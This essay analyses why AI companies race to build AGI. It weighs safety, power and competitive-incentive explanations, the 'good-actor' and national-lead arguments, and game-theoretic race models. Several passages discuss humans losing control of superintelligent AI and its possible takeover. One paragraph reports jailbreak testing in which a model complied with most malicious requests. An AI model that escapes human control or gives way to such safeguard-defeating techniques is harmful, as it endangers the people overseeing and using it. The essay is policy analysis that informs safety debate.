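# Why AI developers race: safety reasoning, the pursuit of power, and competitive incentives

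## The question and the competing explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies are each trying to build it first. Many of their leaders and researchers say that AGI, or the far more capable superintelligence that might follow it, could escape human control and kill everyone. Observers disagree about why the companies are building it anyway, and why they are hurrying. The reason affects what could slow them down. If they race because they fear that a worse developer will get there first, better information about rivals might slow them. If they want control, only outside limits will slow them. If competition drives them, they need an agreement that binds everyone.

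Five developers train most of the leading Western models. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, and later merged it into his rocket company SpaceX as SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its own models under Mark Zuckerberg.

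In July 2026 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun human understanding and control. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) points out that most people who issue such warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, presenting it as a leap toward AGI. Three days later Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That week the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi,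 Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who stayed in his job leading alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

A company is racing if it develops faster, or with less caution, than it would if it had no rivals. Speed alone does not show this, because a developer might hurry for other reasons, and nobody can observe what it would do without rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with that history might push hard for medical AI even without rivals.

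### How distrust produced new developers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed it to offset Google's near-total control of AI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he says that OpenAI's founding, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow. Musk now competes with both companies and has reasons to describe them unkindly, but the admission also reflects poorly on his own judgment.

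Anthropic came out of a similar distrust, this time of OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and rose to run much of its research. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people about the break for *The Atlantic*, and 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises his findings in Chinese. In 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, discussed raising money by auctioning the rights to future AGI among governments, reasoning that governments would eventually seize the technology anyway. That December, Amodei wrote to them that the plan would intensify an arms race. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei also came to believe that Altman could not be trusted. In December 2020 he and six colleagues left, and they founded Anthropic.

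Amodei had earlier tried to change OpenAI from within. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

People who distrusted Google helped to create OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI created Anthropic, so each founding added a competitor. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then left because he thought Anthropic was racing too. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

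### The safety explanation

The safety explanation is that developers race because they believe the danger is lower if they lead. It rests on the good-actor argument, the claim that a careful developer should build AGI first because otherwise a worse one will. The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the simplest version: if unaligned AI could destroy humanity, companies that care about alignment have reason to build AI that powerful before companies that do not. But it adds that nobody knew how to align such systems when it was published, so no developer could be favored as the careful one.

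Amodei is the best-known proponent, though his version is more guarded. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that builders' choices can change the size of the risk. According to him, a careful company can develop and publish safeguards and make rivals copy its practices. He calls this strategy a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He concedes that the main difficulty is that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and being in the lead accelerates the whole field. He keeps the stronger claim for authoritarian states, that they must not build AI first.

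### The power explanation

Critics offer the power explanation, in which developers race to gain wealth, status and control, and use talk of safety to justify it. Much of what they stand to gain is institutional power, an organisation's ability to decide how a technology is built, who gets it and what rules others must follow.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the prophecy of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous capital, little regulation and concentrated authority. Each company can then defend its speed by pointing to a rival that might be less careful. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes AGI as "the argument to end all arguments".

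The critics disagree about what the companies want from government. O'Sullivan thinks they want minimal regulation. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses them of using unproven extinction warnings to restrict smaller rivals, which would take more regulation. A company might want both light rules for itself and heavy ones for newcomers. But if support for regulation and opposition to it both count as evidence of a power grab, the critics need to identify some other conduct that could count against their theory.

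Alexander argues against the cruder form, in which companies invent the danger to sell products or capture regulators. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He also points to a record of Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and before Amodei worked in technology. This is good evidence that the fear is real, but much weaker evidence that fear is why developers build AI, since Amodei could have worried about AI without starting a company to make it.

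### The incentive explanation

The incentive explanation doesn't depend on whether developers' motives are noble or selfish. Competition makes each developer race even if all would prefer to slow down together. A company that keeps going takes customers from rivals that slow down and avoids losing its own to those that don't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sets out this view. It compares the situation to the Cold War nuclear arms race, in which taking part may serve each side's short-term interest and still leave everyone worse off.

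Developers also face financial pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and to justify those valuations they had to keep improving their models and keep customers from moving to cheaper ones. Governments reason similarly about foreign rivals. "We can't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause."

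It is less obvious than Bessent suggests which rival is putting pressure on AI companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the actual race to AGI is among companies headquartered mostly in the United States. If that is right, an American law could remove much of the pressure without any agreement with China. It is also comfortable for a company to believe it has no choice but to race, whether or not that is true.

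### Sincere belief and self-interest

All three explanations can hold for the same company. Its founders may start it because they fear the dangers of AI, find that staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars a year, and come to enjoy the influence that follows. A developer motivated by safety would also want institutional power, because it cannot set safety standards for an industry in which it has no influence, so wanting power does not show which explanation is right. The developer's motives are easier to judge later, when someone else could develop AI as safely and it has to decide whether to let them.

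Self-serving beliefs, which are sincere but shaped by the holder's own interest, make it hardest to tell safety reasoning from the pursuit of power. Someone who holds such a belief is not lying, so no test for lying would expose it. "My company is the careful one" could easily be a belief of this kind, since it is hard to check and very profitable if investors and recruits share it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) interprets Amodei's call to slow down in roughly this way, as self-deception rather than fraud. Goertzel is himself a longtime AGI researcher and is diagnosing Amodei from a distance, so his interpretation shows only that self-deception is a possible explanation.

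Companies can also acquire such beliefs through departures. Researchers who stop believing that their employer makes the world safer tend to quit, so the remaining staff agree with each other more, even though none of them has changed their mind. But departures don't remove all doubt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to employees of AI companies, told Mills that these employees keep asking themselves, "Are we the good guys?"

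Arguments about these companies often fail to distinguish whether a motive is sincere, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the result is good. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* separates the first two questions. It finds deep conviction in the early writings of Amodei and Altman, who saw AI as a winner-take-all contest, but objects that China might act pre-emptively against the leader if it took the same threat seriously. Their conviction doesn't answer this objection. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, raised another objection in TIME in 2023 that doesn't depend on motives. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one, so rushing can be the losing move.

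The results of an action can also differ from its motives. Musk, by his own account, meant to restrain Google but helped start a faster race. Amodei's race to the top depends on the reverse, selfish conduct that does good. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This can work even if the companies don't care about safety, as long as they want to hire the engineers.

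### What each explanation predicts

People with different motives can say the same things, so telling the explanations apart requires looking at what developers do. Four situations are useful for this because a developer's reason for racing should affect how it acts in them.

| Situation | Safety explanation | Power explanation | Incentive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is costly | The developer pays, even if rivals do not, unless paying would hand the lead to someone worse | It keeps the cheap commitments and drops those that threaten its position | It pays if rivals must pay too, and otherwise cuts back |
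| A rival turns out to be weak | It uses the room to slow down | It keeps its speed, or finds another rival to cite | It slows down, provided no other strong rival remains |
| Others offer a joint slowdown | It accepts if it can check that careless rivals comply | It accepts only terms that protect its lead or influence | It accepts if the deal binds everyone, and defects if it does not |
| Control must be shared | It accepts competent outside control | It resists, or gives up the appearance of control and keeps the substance | It accepts if rivals give up as much |

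These are tendencies, and some overlap. How a developer behaves when its rival is weak helps distinguish the pursuit of power from the other two explanations, but not safety reasoning from competitive incentives. Refusing to join a slowdown proves little by itself, because a developer with sincere safety concerns might reject a deal that leaves out a hostile state. Agreeing to join can also mislead, because a freeze benefits whoever is ahead. In both cases, the terms a developer asks for are better evidence of its motives than whether it agrees.

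The first row depends on the idea of a costly signal, an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not make the sacrifice it requires. Signing a letter is a poor signal. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up. According to Alexander, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. That is harder to fake, and greed does not explain it. However, it is evidence about Kokotajlo's motives and only weak evidence about OpenAI's.

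Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. To the extent that he is right, the company recovers part of what it gives up, and a purely ambitious company might make the same sacrifices. The clearest evidence of a motive other than ambition would be a large loss that brought no such return.

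### How talk of a race can start one

The predictions rest on the assumption that there is a rival to race against. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected something real, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. But the rhetoric could also cause harm, because a developer who hears that others are racing has a reason to cut corners, and rivals who see that developer speed up take it as proof that the race exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the warning that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

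Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with several co-authors, one of whom describes their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would fall behind without billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, although China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI and several Chinese executives say they want to build it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States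 not to provoke it into doing so.

Transformer gives one example of how the provocation might work. In the summer of 2025 the US government published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

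## The safety case for being first

A developer that races for the sake of safety relies on the good-actor argument. Developers rarely spell it out in full. It needs five premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not this developer does.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. This developer is more careful, or has better values, than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. Its taking part does not speed up the others enough to cancel the gain.
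5. It can stay careful while it competes.

The argument depends most on the premise about speeding up the others. A developer could be right about everything else, and as careful as it believes, and still do harm if a careless rival sped up to keep pace and finished first. That rival would reach AGI sooner than it otherwise would have, with less safety research to draw on. This premise is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without that developer.

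A company can make the argument about other companies, or a country about other countries, but evidence for one version may not support the other. Even if the United States should stay ahead of China, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should stay ahead of Google.

### From frontier research to a democratic lead

Anthropic at first gave research as its main reason for building advanced models. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models are dangerous, researchers will also need large models to prove it. Some of this work requires developing the model in-house, so renting access to another company's system would not be enough. These are reasons to be near the frontier, but a company could act on them from second or third place. Anthropic wrote at the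 time that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and generally did not publish research that would. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, made the case for a national lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He draws on the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition and Iraq had armies of similar size but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI researchers to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country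 with nuclear weapons. He also argues that a lead would help with safety. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at the most dangerous moment to check its systems.

Amodei took a similar position that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes his call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the democracies without a serious rival.

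*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, links a national lead to safety much as Aschenbrenner had. It argues that democracies should deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give democracies a buffer of a few years to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would restrain the race among companies within the democracies. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* set the target at a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

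The race to the top, Amodei's argument about companies, works differently. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that a careful company can give rivals safeguards and practices to copy, and can tell the public enough about the risks to improve oversight. He denies that this is a rush to beat unsafe builders, and he is right about the mechanism, since rivals can copy a company that isn't first. But he does want democracies to beat authoritarian states, and his denial doesn't cover that contest. Anthropic therefore holds both that it leads other companies by example and that democracies should win a contest with China. Critics who say Anthropic is simply racing overlook the first position.

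### Whether someone else would build it

Amodei argues that AGI is coming anyway because the method for building it is simple. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI almost emerges by itself given enough data and computing power. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

It is hard to dispute that AI would advance nearly as fast without any single company, since the West alone has several other leading developers. The claim is weaker for all of those developers together, and Anthropic's own analysis undermines it. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept close to the frontier partly by exploiting loopholes in export controls and partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If so, Chinese progress would slow when American models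 stopped improving. China has talented researchers and would probably reach the same capabilities eventually, but American developers have much less reason to hurry if China would be slower without them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object more generally that no actor is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to do so. When they wrote, they did not think a true race had begun, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies were still giving away their models for anyone to run. Some of this may have changed since, and commercial competition can be intense without any of these signs. Even so, a government that assumes its rival will race regardless is ignoring its own influence on what the rival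 does.

### What the winner would gain

If AGI turns out to be like most important technologies, being first may matter little. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers. Edison and Ford got rich, but their inventions did not give Menlo Park or Detroit power over the rest of the world, and every developed country soon had the same machines. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. AI would resemble them only if it crossed some threshold and then improved itself enormously within days or weeks. But then its builders would have no time to test one version before the next arrived, so they would be most likely to lose control of AI in the same situation where being first matters most.

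Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. It might need to be many steps ahead, and that lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), train their own model on its outputs, or sabotage the data centers where it runs. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would stop the best-resourced governments. They concede that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, might open a wide enough gap. But it would also raise the chance that humans lose control of the resulting AI, which would leave the leading government with no advantage to use.

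Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is self-defeating. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that three dangers follow.

The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centers or chip factories before the project is finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then it would have had no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Otherwise, to hold off an attack, its rivals would have to believe that they might still win, which means a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. The second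 danger is loss of control. Gradual improvement would let other countries keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which is when existing methods of control are most likely to fail. Even if the leader avoids both dangers, the few people in charge of a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their own country, which could leave a company or a government faction able to overthrow the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

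The argument about war applies even if the advantage isn't real. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But they add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. AI makes such fears more likely, because governments can't count it as they count missiles with satellites, and may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

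A defender of racing can avoid most doubts about dominance by making a more modest claim. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and a permanent winner, and describes a continuing contest in which the leading countries shape the rules and norms for AI. But the less a country gains by being first, the less risk it can justify taking to get there. Amodei also can't rely on the modest claim alone, because in *The Adolescence of Technology* he fears that the leader's advantage could reinforce itself, and he isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman start from those same assumptions.

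### Whether rivals are forced to race

These disputes about danger and dominance affect whether two rivals would be trapped into racing even if both knew the risks. The table shows how one side might value each outcome. The first three columns of numbers follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum as they revise the case for racing, and the last comes from Katzke and Futerman. The numbers are illustrative, so only their order within each column matters.

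| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the dangers | After also doubting dominance | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This side alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two sets of numbers, racing gives each side a better outcome whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up worse off than if neither had. Making a shared race more dangerous is not enough to change this, because the result depends on how much a side gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision does not lower that gain quite enough. With their third set of numbers, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, so a cautious government would still race, since racing never does worse than holding back and does better if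 the rival races. To reverse this result, they need their further claims that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a country can make its rival less likely to race by offering cooperation or threatening retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma in which racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint, because even a lone racer risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Each side then wants to race only if it expects the other to. With their numbers, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. A treaty could give it that much confidence without perfect inspections. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

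Yet Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could convince itself to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in human extinction, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider China building it first as bad as extinction. If they care only about national survival, they will accept the 10% risk and build it. This reasoning is valid if the 20% is fixed, but what China does depends partly on what it expects America to do.

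Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much it could gain by breaking the agreement, and that an intelligence explosion could put a cheat permanently ahead within months. Katzke and Futerman reply that a secret project would need huge data centers, which satellites can see, and that satellite monitoring could be combined with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on much less hardware or across many scattered sites. The disagreement is largely about how visible a secret project would be, which could change with better monitoring.

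### Who counts as the careful one

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community who say that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better for their own group to get there first. But every group can say this. OpenAI's founders said it about Google, and Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei both say that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A Chinese official who distrusted Washington could make the same argument for China getting there first.

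The argument may still be right despite this symmetry, because one of the developers may in fact be more careful. But they cannot each be more careful than the other, so if both are racing to build AGI first for this reason, at least one is mistaken. Because the mistaken developer would be just as confident, a developer's confidence is poor evidence that it is more careful, and the claim needs evidence that outsiders can check.

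Some evidence supports the comparison between countries. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests by a US government center in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic chose these figures to support a policy it favors, and they measure protection against misuse, not the ability to keep control of a superintelligence. They are still evidence that American developers were more careful in at least one respect, but they don't show that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI or Google, the companies likely to benefit if Anthropic stopped.

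The premise also refers to better values, but *Most Technologies Aren't Races* doubts that these would matter much. If AI produced almost unlimited wealth, a ruler would have little reason to oppress anyone, so the essay expects that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Zuckerberg would each do a tolerable job. It therefore opposes accepting a lower chance of survival to get a preferred winner. Amodei strongly disagrees. He fears that a dictator with AI would no longer need soldiers and police, who might refuse orders, and that the dictatorship would therefore become permanent. His fear seems better founded, since rulers have often oppressed people for reasons other than scarcity. But it supports preventing any unaccountable group from controlling AGI, which could include a private company.

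### The effect on everyone else

Amodei claims that a company run as he describes could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. This claim is about the whole industry, so Anthropic's good behavior alone can't establish it. The acceleration he concedes would raise the risk. Formal models of races give different results for how an extra competitor affects safety, so answering the question requires evidence about how particular rivals respond.

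Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its "race to the top" on safety, and so pushes its rivals to do both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the safety practices being spread would be enough to control a superintelligence. If they would, spreading them could justify some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate, in which case Anthropic would be bringing the danger closer while spreading precautions that don't work.

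He also observes that a company can run a race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he says it works less powerfully from there. Amodei's best example, the recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, hardly requires first place. Those companies would have the same reason to respond if Anthropic's models were six months behind, as long as talented people still wanted to work there. (Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its appeal, though he thinks the effects are usually good.) The race to the top is therefore a fairly good argument for Anthropic to exist and do well, but a much weaker one for it to be ahead. For that, the extra influence of first place has to outweigh the extra acceleration, and Amodei offers his company's record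 as evidence without measuring either.

Anthropic's position on this question seems to have changed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The post says Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. An impression is not a written promise, but Anthropic's public 2023 statement that it didn't wish to speed up capabilities is hard to reconcile with leading the field.

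The national version has a similar problem, because talk of a race can help to start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's account "performative" for this reason. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the plan for a democratic coalition in the lead, which its supporters call the "entente", is against America's own security interests. An August 2024 article in Palladium argues that raising the alarm would make sense only if China were already racing at full speed while Washington did nothing, but China was about a year behind at the time. America could be ahead whether or not China was racing at full speed, so advocates of the race need evidence about what Beijing intends as well as about how good its models are.

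### Staying careful in a close race

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic all say that a neck-and-neck race is dangerous and that a lead gives room for caution. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. Each month of delay brings the rival a month closer, so the leader has to decide when to stop slowing down. If it is never willing to let its lead shrink, it won't get the safety benefit that justified seeking the lead.

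Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to stop matters. A developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range the developer knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and testing warns the developer when a new system is about to leave it. But the warning is useless to a developer that competition keeps from stopping, so competition destroys much of the value of the research that was supposed to make it safe. Speed also harms the research itself, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This weakens Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models, since researchers benefit from time with those models as well as access to them.

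Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. This argument is a good answer to people who oppose any safety rule in the name of beating China. It is less helpful on larger sacrifices that might become necessary, such as the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagines, which would use up half of a one-year lead.

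Competition may lead companies to drop even inexpensive safeguards. Amodei reports that the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which other companies remove their filters to save money, and concludes that no single company can solve the problem voluntarily. By his account, competition will erode safeguards unless governments require them. A developer can still choose to be more careful than its rivals, but the good-actor argument holds only if it stays more careful as costs rise, and the case for regulation assumes that many companies won't.

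Another question is when a careful developer would give up. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though AI safety might be essentially unsolvable unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently. The two statements are compatible, because the company may have learned a great deal in between. But the later one shifts the burden of proof from those who want to continue to those who want to stop.

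### What public statements show about motive

These objections don't show that developers race for power, because people can sincerely believe a bad argument. Developers' statements are still some evidence of why they race, and some kinds of statement are better evidence than others.

Consistency over time is some evidence of sincerity, because people who invent reasons to suit the moment tend to change them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz finds Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier statements and work. In that essay, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, but by the autumn he was arguing for a slower pace. He had also written in the essay that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, so the change followed a rule he had stated in advance. It also went against his company's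 apparent commercial interest, although a slowdown can benefit a leading company too.

Outsiders have more reason to doubt Anthropic's position on the frontier than its warnings about AI. Its leaders have said for years that AI is dangerous, but their view of how close to the frontier a careful company should be has shifted in the direction that brings more revenue and influence. The shift could be self-serving, or they could have honestly learned that a company behind the frontier has little influence.

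Admissions against interest are better evidence, since someone who only wanted to sell an idea would leave out its weak points. Anthropic said in 2023 that its expectations of rapid progress might be biased by its work on AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and other undemocratic states with large data centers. He calls this awkward for a chief executive to say, and asks for close scrutiny of how such companies are governed. A crude pursuit of power does not explain these remarks well. They are limited evidence, though, because frankness also wins trust, which is valuable to a company whose reputation rests on being careful, and because Amodei's warning is about AI companies in general. An admission that exposed his own company to a specific and burdensome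 constraint would be stronger evidence.

After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund of the same name, which manages over $1.5 billion according to a course page at Aalborg University. He now profits if investors share his view of AI's importance, which gives him a reason not to reconsider what he wrote about the pace of AI. But the fund also suggests that he meant it, since someone who believed his predictions would invest in AI.

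Amodei and Aschenbrenner both write with evident feeling about the stakes, but a sincere tone is very weak evidence that their reasoning is sound, because people can express a self-serving belief just as sincerely as a well-reasoned one. A promise to stop if AI proves too dangerous is also weak evidence unless the developer names in advance the findings that would make it stop, because a company that profits from continuing will find it easy to judge ambiguous evidence insufficient.

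## What mathematical models of races show

To study how competitors respond to one another, game theorists write down what each competitor wants and can do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on or disputes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

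A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let the leader win, which gives it a payoff of 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. It can also cut its own safety to just under s − D, which gives it the higher score and a payoff of about s − D. Cutting safety is better for the runner-up if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

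With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The runner-up could win by setting its safety just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it (0.5 × 0.6). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader dislikes disaster as much as before, but takes more risk because the runner-up is now willing to.

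### What a well-meaning newcomer does

Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so its safety is 0.8. Some people who think the leader is too careless found a new team, which enters the race only 0.1 behind. The leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. The newcomer causes this without winning, because the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead of it. If the newcomer instead enters 0.1 in front, its own safety has to drop to 0.2 because the old leader is now close behind.

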